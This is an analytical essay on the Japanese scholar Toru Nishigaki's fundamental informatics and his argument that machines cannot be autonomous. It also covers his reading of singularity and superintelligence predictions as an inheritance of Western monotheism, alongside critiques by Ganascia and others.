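# Toru Nishigaki's critique of the singularity and superintelligence

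## Who Toru Nishigaki is and what fundamental informatics says

Toru Nishigaki (西垣通), a Japanese computer engineer who became a scholar of information, holds that machines cannot be autonomous in the way living things are. Nishigaki traces the belief that a machine will one day surpass humanity to Western monotheism, and thinks people should instead fear others misusing AI and their own readiness to let it make judgements for them.

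Toru Nishigaki criticizes two predictions, the singularity and superintelligence. The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes impossible to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field. According to *はじめに* (2016), the preface to a Japanese book on the philosophy of the information society, people in Japan began to talk of the singularity as a real prospect in 2015. By then Nishigaki had spent more than a decade on fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), the theory of information behind his critique. It starts from meaning for a living thing and treats the data in machines as derived from that meaning. Much of the work exists only in Japanese.

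### From Hitachi to the humanities

Nishigaki was born in 1948, studied mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo and took a doctorate in engineering. The profile in *リンゴが何にも言わなくても 人間としての成長とは 西垣通・東大名誉教授に聞く* (2026), an Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+ interview about children and digital technology, lists posts as a senior researcher at the electronics company Hitachi and a visiting researcher at Stanford University. Nishigaki (2012), in the lecture slides *情報と心* ("Information and Mind"), described a later move from computer engineering to informatics and from the sciences to the humanities. The entry for *西垣 通* in Japan's national database of research grants lists Nishigaki as a professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Social Science in 1998 and at the university's graduate school of interdisciplinary information studies in 2006. Nishigaki then took a post at Tokyo Keizai University.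 Tokyo Keizai University (2025) invited Nishigaki to lecture in November 2025 on communication in the age of AI, from the standpoint of fundamental informatics.

『デジタル・ナルシス』 ("Digital Narcissus", 1991), from the early part of this move, is about the founders of computing. Its subtitle translates as "the desires of the pioneers of information science". By asking what the founders desired, Nishigaki treats the computer as a product of desire as well as technique. He later extends this question to a whole civilisation when he describes superintelligence as a religious inheritance.

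Nishigaki set out the theory later, in the 2004 book 『基礎情報学』, and applied it to AI later still. *Toru NISHIGAKI. The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics* (Yoneyama, 2019) reviews a volume subtitled "Can Artificial Intelligence Live in its Own World?" Nishigaki's most recent book, 『AI人類学』 ("AI Anthropology", May 2026), came out eight years after 『AI原論』. Miyamoto's review on the publisher's own site, *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか*, presents the book as a "third way" between simply affirming AI and rejecting it.

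### A thick book with little in it

In *基礎情報学の射程* ("The Range of Fundamental Informatics", about 2012), Nishigaki reports asking graduate students of informatics what information is and how to measure it. Their answers varied wildly, and able students confused a probabilistic quantity with a sense of how much a text conveys. He asks them whether someone who finishes a thick book and says it held little information is contradicting themselves.

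Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, published a measure of information in 1948. He was working out how much signal a telecommunications line must carry to reproduce a message at the far end. In his measure, a symbol that occurs with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so rare symbols count for more, and the average for a source is H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. A string of 500,000 letters drawn at random from a 26-letter alphabet carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits per letter and about 2.35 million bits in total. A real book of that length scores lower, because letters in English follow one another in fairly predictable ways, but its total is still large. The total doesn't depend on whether the book taught its reader anything.

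Scholars who speak of information usually mean this quantity, as Nishida (2011) points out in *情報概念の系譜* ("A Genealogy of the Concept of Information"), whereas a Japanese dictionary defines the word as news of some matter, or as knowledge that people need in order to judge and act. Many critics conclude that Shannon's theory cannot handle meaning and that a new theory is needed. *「情報」に関する１３章* ("Thirteen Chapters on 'Information'"; Iba, 2002), an essay that grew out of a workshop at Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics, calls this in a sense a misunderstanding. Iba has a point, because one can calculate the bits relative to what a particular reader already expects, and then a thick book full of familiar things contains very little information. But the random letters remain a problem. The same reader cannot predict them, so they score near the maximum even though the reader learns nothing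 from them.

Nishigaki traces the confusion to people who applied Shannon's engineering diagram to human conversation. He singles out the linguist Roman Jakobson, whose scheme of communication encouraged people to think of meaning as a parcel that a sender hands to a receiver. He does not blame Shannon, who knew that the theory left meaning out.

### Information as significance for a living thing

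In fundamental informatics, information is whatever produces significance for a living thing and forms its structure of meaning. "Significance" here means value, or whatever matters to the creature in staying alive, which is broader than a word's dictionary meaning. Nishigaki separately describes the physical carrier as "a pattern by which a living thing generates patterns", but the information lies in the carrier's effect on what the living thing does, not in the carrier itself.

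This significance comes from the creature's own activity, not from outside. When a choice turns out to be useful, it becomes part of the creature's structure of meaning, which shapes its next choice. Meaning therefore appears after the act, as a residue of living. This explains the remark about the thick book, which left its reader's structure of meaning almost unchanged.

Nishigaki distinguishes three kinds of information, each derived from the one before. When someone reads a novel, patterns of firing spread through the brain along paths laid down by earlier experience. The resulting change to memory is **life information**, the first kind. Two readers of the same novel will not undergo the same change, and the images and feelings that come with it are specific to that reader and occasion.

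The reader then puts some of this into words, at first silently. Words are symbols that a society shares and that last beyond the moment. A description in such symbols is **social information**. The 2026 interview gives a simpler example, in which a small child's words "I'm hungry" come from a bodily need.

When the reader emails a friend, the mail program and the network process the characters by rules unrelated to their meaning. Symbols separated from their meaning in this way are **mechanical information**, the only kind to which Shannon's theory applies. Mechanical information is older than computers, since Nishigaki includes the characters that ancient scribes copied.

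For Nishigaki, all mechanical information is also social information, and all social information is also life information; they differ in which aspect is in the foreground. He calls it an elementary mistake to treat them as separate categories, with DNA as life information, the mass media as social information and digital files as mechanical information. Text on the internet is mechanical, but it still has latent meaning for people's lives. Influence also runs in both directions, since words that form in the mind give rise to new images there, and a printed poem can move a stranger.

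AI is hard to fit into this scheme. For most of history, people used scribes, presses and recordings to carry symbols unchanged, and the audience still received and interpreted them as somebody's message. Around 2012, a decade before chatbots spread, Nishigaki saw that AI programs were instead transforming and multiplying symbols by rules unrelated to any human interpretation, and so evoking new meanings in people directly. This describes fairly well what happens when a generated paragraph moves its reader. If all mechanical information is at bottom life information, the paragraph must derive from the life information of the people who wrote the training text, though its connection to any one of them is weak.

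### Closed systems and the observer inside

Nishigaki bases his claim that only living things have significance on the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell is a network of processes that keep producing the network's own components. A machine, by contrast, is made by something else and produces something other than itself.

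Maturana arrived at the idea of closure by studying pigeons. An engineer would expect an input to determine an output, but the wavelength of light falling on a pigeon's eye showed no clear correlation with the pattern of excitation in the retina. The bird's nervous system seemed to use its own past experience as its reference, and in that sense it was closed. An animal that is closed in this way still eats and breathes. In *Close-and-Open*, which builds on Nishigaki's model, Harashima (2015) treats material openness and informational closure as conditions that a living system meets together.

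If organisms are closed, it matters whether an observer is inside or outside them. In Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the mid-century science of control by feedback, an engineer observes a system from outside and controls it, as a thermostat controls a boiler. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster, at the University of Illinois, included the observer in the model. An organism constructs its world from within and can never compare the construction with an original. The literary scholar Bruce Clarke and the media scholar Mark Hansen named the theories that share this approach neocybernetics, and Nishigaki has counted fundamental informatics among them since 2009.

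Nishigaki denies that this is solipsism. In his account, what people call the real world emerges from many living observers observing one another. But this account still allows no view from outside all observers, so anyone who accepts it will distrust from the start the idea of a machine that possesses universal truth.

### How closed minds hold a meeting

If minds are closed, nothing passes between them, which is a problem for a theory of information. Maturana and Varela accepted this, and Nishida (2011), in *The Relationship between Autopoiesis Theory and Biosemiotics*, quotes them as excluding coding and transmission from the workings of an autopoietic system altogether. Nishigaki agrees that, strictly speaking, meaning is never transmitted. But simply denying transmission achieves little in a society whose common sense follows Shannon's diagram, so Nishigaki tries to explain why transmission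 *seems* to happen. Nishigaki calls this appearance pseudo-transmission and explains it with a model called the hierarchical autonomous communication system, or HACS.

The components of a HACS are communications, which are events rather than people or cells. Each HACS is coupled with a human mind that observes and describes it. One HACS can rank above another, whereas theorists usually treat autopoietic systems as equals.

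Nishigaki uses the example of a company meeting. Each employee's mind produces its own thoughts, and in principle an employee can think anything. The company is a system above these minds, and its components are the exchanges in the meeting. When employee A says something relevant, employee B agrees or objects, and the remark goes into the minutes, a communication has taken place in the company's system. For Nishigaki, this is what "A informed B" means. If A goes off topic and B does not react, the transmission has failed. Nobody can verify whether B understood what A had in mind. Nishigaki claims only that continuing communication is necessary for some meaning to have got across.

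The company also constrains its members, eventually pushing out those who keep missing the point. From the company's viewpoint, employees behave like heteronomous systems, whose rules come from outside. From their own viewpoint, they think for themselves, and they mostly don't notice the constraint because it has become part of their surroundings. Over time, their remarks also change the company's direction. Nishigaki regards both descriptions as legitimate, each for its own observer, which is how the theory reconciles the autonomy of living things with a society full of rules.

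The theory also explains objective knowledge. When two employees disagree, no one can step outside both minds to see who is right, so the company relies on precedent, custom or the boss's wishes. Nishigaki calls the result pseudo-objective knowledge. It holds within the system that produced it, but a higher or neighbouring system may overturn it. Nishigaki includes scientific claims in this category, although they face stricter tests, because a learned society judges them by its own structure of meaning. When a quiz host tells a contestant the correct answer, a fact appears to pass between them, as in Shannon's diagram, because both already share a fixed scheme of concepts. Nishigaki writes that an information society is one that imposes this condition on everyone.

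Making so much depend on viewpoint leaves the theory open to an objection. If an employee can look heteronomous from above and autonomous from within, a computer might also be autonomous from a viewpoint its programmers do not have. The hierarchy alone does not rule this out. Nishigaki rules it out with a separate claim that a computer's rules always come from outside, even when it learns.

### Does the definition assume what it should prove?

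The main objection to fundamental informatics is that it builds life into the definition of information. If information means significance for a living thing, then by definition no computer has information of its own, whatever computers go on to do. The philosopher Luciano Floridi starts from data instead. In *情報圏の構築に向けた複数のアプローチ*, a commentary in the Japanese translation of Floridi's short introduction to information, Kawashima (2021) presents Floridi's theory and neocybernetics as different approaches.

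Takeuchi made a different criticism in a 2011 book, arguing that Nishigaki makes life information the root of everything and neglects what society does to human life. Nishigaki replies that the information society stifles life through social activity and technology, and that his theory exists to analyse this. His reply seems fair, because much of the model concerns the constraints that an organisation puts on its members.

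Nishigaki's reason for this definition is partly practical. Engineers set meaning aside in order to compute, social scientists take it for granted, and the information society mixes the two. Nishigaki warns that if people go on computerising society without asking what meaning is, they will mechanise human activity, suppress freedom and let the power to think decline. A definition that starts from life keeps data tied to the people to whom it matters. Søren Brier, whose theory of cybersemiotics combines cybernetics with the study of signs, reached a similar position independently; Nishida quotes Brier's view that meaning is "very much tied to biological existence".

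The starting point is therefore not eccentric. The thick book shows that the quantity of signal and its significance for a reader do not always match, which is a good reason to keep two concepts of information. It does not prove that significance can arise only in organisms. To establish a permanent limit on machines, Nishigaki needs the further argument that no machine can set its own rules, and the critique of superintelligence depends far more on that argument than on the definition.

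## Why Nishigaki holds that machines cannot be autonomous

Nishigaki does not apply to computers the double description he applies to employees, because people set a computer's rules from outside. A living thing changes its own rules, and no observer can fully know how. Software that learns still runs on rules people gave it, so Nishigaki holds that it has no mind or will of its own.

Nishigaki worked this out around 2012 in *The Range of Fundamental Informatics* and presented the division between living things and machines to general readers in 『ビッグデータと人工知能』 ("Big Data and Artificial Intelligence", 2016), published the year Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hitachi's interview series with Nishigaki, from the same period, introduces him as someone who had followed AI research since the 1980s and was observing the excitement calmly. The first four chapters of 『AI原論』 ("Principles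 of AI", 2018) add the philosophy. Yamamoto summarises each chapter in *Book Review: Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*.

### Replaying the machine

In the 2012 paper, an autonomous system sets its own rules of operation by reference to itself. A heteronomous system follows explicit rules set from outside, so an observer can in principle predict its output from its input. Nishigaki points out that "program" means "write beforehand": a programmer works out in advance how the program will handle any input that might arrive. Someone who feels they are conversing with a website is entering data that its designers foresaw and receiving output produced by rules they also foresaw.

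Nishigaki argues that a machine is not autonomous because one can always replay it, even if hardly anyone can predict what it will do next. He acknowledges that engineers call many machines autonomous, and that a program that adjusts its parameters to its inputs may seem to an observer no more heteronomous than a person. Such a program gives the output *yₜ* = *f*(*xₜ*, *θₜ*), where *xₜ* is the current input and *θₜ* stands for the adjustable parameters, and then updates the parameters by *θₜ₊₁* = *g*(*θₜ*, *xₜ*). People supply *f*, *g* and the starting parameters, and learning changes *θ* but leaves *g* as the engineers wrote it. Anyone who has these and the full series of inputs can compute the next output, and will get the same answer whenever they do it. Programmers do this when they debug.

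A living thing's next response depends on how it has operated before as well as on its inputs. Nishigaki takes this idea from von Foerster and describes the rule a living thing follows as a functional, meaning a function that has earlier functions among its arguments. He adds that no observer can know the form of this functional. A pet owner, for example, knows the animal's habits but not its rules. The owner expects it to eat its favourite food and, if it refuses, can only guess whether it is full, unwell or tired of the food.

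According to Yamamoto's summary of the 2018 book, Nishigaki defines a machine as an "open heteronomous system" and a living thing as a "closed autonomous system". A living thing changes its rules according to what Nishigaki calls a meta-rule. The meta-rule also changes, and nobody outside can observe how. An observer could in principle trace such changes in an AI, though this may be hard in practice. Yamamoto finds the definition convincing, partly because people use "autonomous" so loosely.

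In *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social Change from the Coexistence of People and AI"), the AI researcher Satoshi Kurihara uses "autonomous" in the engineers' sense, for an AI that has a purpose and chooses suitable actions without detailed instructions. Nishigaki need not deny that such systems exist. In a table in 『未来技術の倫理』 ("The Ethics of Future Technology"), Kawashima, who also works with neocybernetics, attributes learning to both people and machines, and autonomy to both in different senses of the word, but autopoiesis, or self-production, only to people.

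The claim that machines have no mind goes further than the claim that their rules come from outside. In Yamamoto's account, Nishigaki holds that a mind is the world a living thing builds from within as it acts, so nobody can find one by inspecting a brain from outside. A computer does not build such a world. In *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, Kawashima (2016) adds that current AI must produce outputs for purposes that people have set. In *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era*, a short English text (*kokoro* means heart and mind), Nishigaki allows that complex and opaque programs may be "pseudo-autonomous", but denies that they have free will. This step is weaker than the previous one, because a system that engineers can describe completely from outside may still have an inside.

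### Noise, evolution and upbringing

Unpredictability does not show autonomy. A computer that draws numbers from physical noise in a chip is unpredictable even to its designers, but nobody credits it with a will. Nishigaki could reply that the noise is one more input, and that anyone who records it can reproduce the machine's behavior. But a determinist could say the same of the pet. If someone recorded everything that reached the animal, along with the starting state of every cell, its refusal of the food might be predictable too. Nobody can make that record, but this is only a limit on what observers can find out, and Nishigaki wants a difference in kind between living things and machines.

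The functional does not distinguish living things from machines, because a learning program's next rule also depends on its earlier rule, since *g* acts on *θ*. Nishigaki's argument therefore depends on the claim that the living functional is unknowable in principle. He bases this claim on the neocybernetic premise that no one can stand outside all observers. That premise may well rule out a complete description of a cat, but it fits badly with his confidence that an outside description of a computer leaves nothing out.

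People did not choose all their own rules either. Evolution shaped the human nervous system and how experience can alter it, and parents and schools supplied much of the rest. If a system with rules from outside cannot be autonomous, then children seem not to be autonomous. Nishigaki can answer the point about upbringing with the two viewpoints of the company meeting, since a pupil constrained by a school can still think autonomously from within. He could also reply that evolution involved no written specification, and that each organism produces the parts that embody its rules.

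If Nishigaki answers in this way, self-production becomes the criterion, and the origin of the rules matters less. The biologist Johannes Jaeger also relies on differences between living and algorithmic systems when he concludes, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), that artificial "agents" are not and will not become proper agents. But self-production does not obviously exclude every machine. Maturana and Varela's definition, which Kyushu University quotes in an introduction to the idea, describes a living system as an "autopoietic machine". They contrasted machines that produce themselves with machines that produce something else, and engineers might one day build the self-producing kind.

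In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini agrees with Nishigaki that organisms harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems pursue only goals assigned from outside. But Hossaini thinks that strong agency of the biological sort could emerge in digital systems, even without high intelligence. If so, Nishigaki's claim that machines cannot be autonomous holds only for present computers.

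### The cat and the yellowtail

In 2012 Google researchers trained a neural network on unlabelled still images from YouTube videos, and one of its units learned to respond strongly to cats' faces. Many people concluded that a machine had formed a concept by itself. Matsuo's slides *人工知能の未来* ("The Future of Artificial Intelligence") label "Google's cat" with the word *signifié*, the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's term for the concept a word expresses. The label suggests that the network already had the concept and lacked only the word for it.

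Nishigaki disagrees, according to Yamamoto. The network sorted images by visual pattern, and its grouping happened to match one that people use. Human concepts often depend on more than looks. Japanese supermarkets sell farmed yellowtail as *hamachi* and wild yellowtail as *buri*, names that tell shoppers where the fish came from, though both are the same species. A network trained only on pictures of fish would not necessarily separate the two, even if farmed fish do look slightly different.

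This argument works well against the network of 2012 but less well against a language model, which learns the words *hamachi* and *buri* from text and can explain the difference to a shopper. Nishigaki could still say that the distinction exists because people buy and eat fish, and that the model learned it from them. That seems right, but it concerns where the meaning comes from and doesn't limit which distinctions a machine can handle.

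Keita Nishiyama, who wrote a 2020 book with Matsuo and Kobayashi, takes the opposite view. In *人工知能がもたらす新しい世界像* ("The New World Picture that AI Brings"), Nishiyama (2023) argues that a deep-learning system does more than follow its designers' rules or replay stored information. AlphaGo, for example, discovered winning patterns rather than memorising old games. Nishiyama, Matsuo and Kobayashi expect that one mechanism will turn out to underlie human intelligence, living things in general and AI. Nishiyama takes the elements of this mechanism from work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. They are a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings, the emergence of new properties, and the layers that this boundary and emergence produce.

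Nishiyama and Nishigaki disagree less about AlphaGo itself than they seem to. Engineers wrote the learning procedure, and the program found the patterns. Nishigaki's argument is about the procedure. But it makes little sense to credit the engineers with discovering how to win, because they could not have played those games.

### A network of specialised AIs

Nishigaki denies that connecting many AIs would produce "strong AI", a machine that acts as a conscious subject. 『AI原論』 considers a cloud network in which specialised AIs exchange and share information, and Yamamoto reports that Nishigaki thinks such a network may come closer to strong AI than anything else. But its parts are heteronomous, and people also describe how the whole network works, so nothing guarantees that it will reach a truth beyond human knowledge. It might still look autonomous, because people who deal with it would often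 be unable to tell whether a person or a program had answered.

Nishigaki's treatment of companies makes his claim that machines cannot be autonomous harder to defend. Fundamental informatics counts a company as an autonomous system even though it is not an organism, which raises the question of why a network of AIs could not count as one too. In his model, every such system must be coupled with a human mind that observes and describes it. A network of AIs might therefore qualify if it included people, but not if it consisted only of programs. This conclusion follows from how he defined the system, so it will not persuade someone who doubts the definition.

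Mark Hansen, one of the scholars who named neocybernetics, argues that people and their computational agents can form provisional closed systems, which last as long as they think together. The psychoanalyst Félix Guattari had already suggested that a machine that does not produce itself in isolation might become autopoietic in cooperation with people. Nishigaki replied in 2012 that Hansen had misunderstood closure. Hansen treats a system as closed when it is less complex inside than its surroundings, but Maturana's pigeon is closed because it interprets the world through its own experience, and adding complicated devices to its surroundings does not change that. This is a good reply to anyone who expects complexity alone to produce a mind, but it is less effective against the example of a network whose programs record their own past exchanges and use those records when they respond.

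### Drawing from a list, or adding to it

In the third chapter of 『AI原論』, Nishigaki looks for a philosophical basis for AI in the work of the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux. Since Kant, most philosophers have held that people know the world only as it relates to them, a view Meillassoux calls correlationism. Meillassoux wants to speak again of things as they are without us, so he gives up the principle that everything has a reason for being as it is. Facts are then absolute but contingent, and even the laws of nature could change without a reason.

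Meillassoux separates potentiality from virtuality. When someone throws a die, the six faces are its potentialities, and chance selects one. A virtuality cannot be listed as a possible outcome before it happens. In Yamamoto's summary, Nishigaki limits machines to potentiality because they answer from a probability model of past data. Living things also have access to virtuality because they try to survive in situations they have never met, in time that cannot be repeated. The origin of life is his example of something really new.

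The distinction is clear enough, but it does not separate machines from organisms as neatly as Nishigaki needs. For Meillassoux, contingency belongs to the whole world, including computers. If new laws can appear without a reason, nothing limits them to living things. A fixed list of possibilities can also be enormous. The set of all possible five-page texts in a given alphabet is finite, but it contains every five-page poem or proof that anyone will ever write in that alphabet, so a system confined to it can still produce something nobody has seen.

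Nishigaki does not ultimately adopt Meillassoux's realism, although Yamamoto's English abstract gives the impression that he does. Meillassoux relies on scientific statements about the time before life, which seem true whether or not anyone was there to observe. Nishigaki regards such statements as hypotheses within a story about the world that many scientists currently believe and may later correct, so he holds that scientific knowledge still depends on observers. He therefore prefers neocybernetics, which puts the observer at the centre. But he keeps the contrast between potentiality and virtuality without the realism that supported it, so he needs other evidence that programs working from past data cannot produce anything new.

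### The "Apple Song" and the wet ground

『AI人類学』 (2026) applies the critique to generative AI. The National Diet Library's catalogue record lists large language models and the singularity hypothesis among the subjects of its first chapter. In the Asahi interview of May 2026, Nishigaki says he admires the engineering, but he describes the output as plausible text that a system produces by calculating, from the statistics of a vast body of writing, which word should follow which. Unlike a hungry child, a language model has no bodily need prompting its words.

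Nishigaki illustrates the difference with the "Apple Song", a Japanese hit from just after the Second World War. In the lyrics, the apple says nothing, but its feelings are easy to understand. Apples have no feelings, yet people grasp the line the first time they hear it. Nishigaki attributes this to imagination and to a heart that can sympathise with others. A chatbot can explain the metaphor quite well, so the ability to interpret it is not enough to distinguish people from machines. Presumably he means that listeners have feelings of their own, which they attribute to the apple.

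Nishigaki also argues from abduction, which is inference to the most plausible hypothesis. Someone who finds the ground wet in the morning infers that it rained overnight, though a neighbour may have watered it or a pipe may have leaked. People with different experiences think of different hypotheses. He thinks people use abduction to cope with entirely new situations, and that AI is decisively different because it relies only on past data.

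The example shows little difference between humans and machines. A chatbot asked why the ground is wet will suggest rain, a hose and a leaking pipe. Human abduction also relies on the past, as Nishigaki accepts when he bases it on experience. "Past data" is no longer limited to what people have written. Developers also train language models by rewarding successful answers, so the models learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games.

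### Two proofs from late 2026

Within seven months of the interview, AI systems had settled two well-known open problems. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem is that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, adds that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

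On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in the space into another, and a nontrivial subspace is one that is neither the whole space nor just zero. An internal Anthropic model constructed a counterexample, showing that the answer is no, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

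No archive of past data contained either proof. If Nishigaki means that a system trained on the past cannot find anything new to humanity, he is wrong. He could appeal to potentiality and say that the axioms of mathematics already fix what can be proved, but they do so for human mathematicians too, so the claim would no longer identify something that people can do and machines cannot. He would have a stronger case if he said that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a driver or a parent in an unfamiliar situation gets no such check. That is a reason to doubt that AI will do equally well everywhere, but it does not depend on who wrote the rules.

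Heteronomy therefore does not limit a machine's performance, and a machine could be superintelligent without being autonomous in Nishigaki's sense. A system can follow a learning procedure that engineers gave it and still outdo those engineers, as AlphaGo did at Go. Kurihara doubts that present AI can create ideas from nothing, but thinks that AI may eventually make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

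The proofs do not settle whether a machine can mean or want anything. People posed both problems and cared about the answers long before a model worked on them. A proof checker accepts a valid argument whether or not its author understood it or wanted it to succeed. Nishigaki's view that meaning begins with a body and its needs could be true even of a machine that proves theorems.

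## Superintelligence as a religious idea, and the debate in Japan

In 『AI原論』, Nishigaki also examines the people who believe in superintelligence. He argues that their hopes conflict with the method they propose, and he explains those hopes through the history of Christianity.

### Copying an imperfect brain

Kurzweil expects engineers to reach superhuman intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain, and he expects people eventually to upload their minds to computers. He and other transhumanists, who want technology to carry humans beyond their biological limits, expect the copied brain to attain what Nishigaki calls absolute knowledge (絶対知), universal truth that does not depend on any observer. According to Yamamoto's summary, Nishigaki finds this contradictory because copying a brain means imitating human knowledge, and human brains are imperfect.

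Nishigaki opens the book by asking whether the goal of AI is knowledge that helps a living thing survive or knowledge that is absolutely true. He thinks AI researchers tend to seek absolute truth because they share a naive realism, the belief that the world exists objectively just as people perceive it. But researchers' aims have varied, and it is hard to describe them all as a search for absolute truth. In Yamamoto's account, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s hoped to reach absolute truth by combining logical symbols, those in the 1980s wanted useful knowledge from experts, and those in the 2010s wanted machines with humanlike minds and feelings.

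The contradiction also holds only if Kurzweil promises absolute knowledge, and superintelligence requires much less. If engineers copied an ordinary brain, faults included, and ran the copy a thousand times faster, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A thousand such copies could divide a problem among themselves and outdo any human team at many tasks, despite having the original's blind spots. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil himself wrote that evolution moves toward the unlimited knowledge and creativity that monotheists attribute to God, but never quite gets there. The passage weakens the charge of contradiction, but it is also some of the best evidence for Nishigaki's religious reading of Kurzweil.

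The philosopher Kaori Ishida explains the second half of the argument in *The Dissolution of the Self* (2018). If the goal of AI is practical knowledge instead, the ambiguity of words becomes a problem, because statements that each make sense may contradict one another once a computer combines them. Nishigaki accuses believers in the singularity of avoiding this problem. It was serious for the expert systems of the 1980s, for which engineers wrote down knowledge as separate statements. Language models learn words from their contexts and handle ambiguity far better.

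### A creator, a text and a chosen few

The fifth chapter of 『AI原論』 is about why people in the West accept transhumanism so readily. Nishigaki's answer is monotheism, by which he means Christian thought with ancient Judaism at its core. According to Yamamoto, he explains transhumanism by three ideas:

- A single God, who has a plan of salvation, created the universe.
- God's design is written in *logos*, the Greek term for both word and reason, so people can recover it by reasoning correctly.
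- Only a chosen few, the clergy, may interpret the logos and work to bring about justice.

Put engineers in place of the clergy and code in place of scripture, and the result does look rather like Kurzweil's programme.

Nishigaki then traces these ideas through history, starting with Paul, who opened Christianity to people who were not Jews by teaching that whoever believes will be saved. Christianity helped keep order in the Roman Empire, and the empire's rulers recognised it so that they could use it. In 325 the Council of Nicaea adopted the doctrine of the Trinity, in which Father, Son and Holy Spirit are one God. Nishigaki thinks this also suited the rulers, because if the words of Jesus are God's words, whoever preaches them can claim God's authority. He believes this authority drove Christianity's conquest of the world. The Trinity also unites God and human in one person, and Nishigaki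 sees this as the root of AI researchers' confusion about their goal, since they copy the human mind but expect the result to be divine.

Ishida adds early modern thought as a step between Christianity and modern science. Early modern thinkers believed that God had hidden simple, elegant laws throughout the universe. Leibniz, for example, compared mind and body to two clocks that God had built so well that they always agree. On this view, anyone who found all the laws could predict events and even create things, and so would be in God's position. In Ishida's view, this belief still underlies modern science and supports the theory of the singularity.

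The Enlightenment taught people who had feared divine punishment to see themselves as rational individuals, and they began to work for a free society and technical progress. To explain the present, Nishigaki points to the Calvinist doctrine of predestination and the idea that success proves God has chosen someone for salvation. Jesus reached out to the poor, but salvation now goes to the rich, whose businesses draw on logic and scientific knowledge. Nishigaki thinks that as society splits into a few winners and a poor majority, the singularity has begun to serve the majority as a "new mystical story". He fears that they will then treat a machine's output as an oracle.

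Some of this history is imprecise. The bishops at Nicaea declared that the Son is of one substance with the Father, but they did not give preachers that status. Nishigaki would have found better support in Athanasius, a defender of Nicaea, who wrote that God became human so that humans might become god. The point about success resembles Max Weber's argument in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, but Weber found the anxious search for signs of salvation among Calvin's followers more than in Calvin himself. As for the poor majority, Yamamoto cites no evidence from the book about who believes in the singularity.

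### Ganascia's Gnostics

A year before 『AI原論』, the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had also compared the singularity to a religion. He studied both engineering and philosophy, as he told La Réserve Magazine in *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?* In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017), he starts with Kurzweil's forecast, which relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If that continued, the number would grow by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, in thirty years and about a billion in sixty. Ganascia objects that Gordon Moore described an industry trend, which nothing guarantees will continue. Engineers cannot shrink transistors indefinitely, and even unlimited computing power would not by itself produce a mind. In a blog review of the book, *The pseudo-scientific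 vision of the evolution*, Ben-Ari (2017) also complains that such forecasts ignore wars, famines and global warming.

Ganascia is right about extrapolation, but his point weakens the case for superintelligence less than it did in 2017. Developers have since improved AI a great deal with larger data centres and better training methods, so progress has not depended on smaller transistors.

Ganascia compares belief in the singularity to Gnosticism, a group of religious movements from the first centuries of Christianity. Many Gnostics taught that a lesser god had made the material world badly and that secret knowledge would free the spirit from the body. Believers in the singularity likewise regard nature as defective and hope to free the mind from the body by uploading it. The publisher's description of Ganascia's book calls their outlook a new millenarianism, the expectation that a wholly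 new age is about to begin.

Gnosticism fits uploading better than anything in Nishigaki's account, but it also poses a problem for him. Nishigaki traces the singularity through Nicaea and the official church, which condemned the Gnostics. For the church, a world written in logos was the work of a good creator and worth studying, whereas the Gnostics wanted to escape from the world. If the singularity resembles both the orthodox faith and the heresy it fought, then resemblance is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

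Ganascia and Nishigaki agree that money matters. Nishigaki treats wealth as part of the religious story, a new mark of the chosen, while Ganascia asks what technology companies gain from the prediction. Companies that warn of the dangers of their own products look powerful and responsible, and the warnings draw public attention away from the influence they already have. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, likewise argues that technology's "prophets" present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. One can check this kind of claim against what companies do, but it is harder to check a claim about religious descent from the fourth century.

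It is unconfirmed whether Nishigaki wrote a commentary for the Japanese edition of Ganascia's book, reviewed it or only spoke about it. The similarity between the two books therefore doesn't show that either author drew on the other.

### Likeness and descent

A correct account of where an idea came from does not show that the idea is false. Johannes Kepler looked for God's geometry in the heavens, and his laws of planetary motion do not depend on his religious beliefs. Still, if people expect the singularity only because they inherited a hope of salvation, their confidence is no evidence that it will happen. But the forecast might also rest on measurements and experiments, which a critic has to examine directly.

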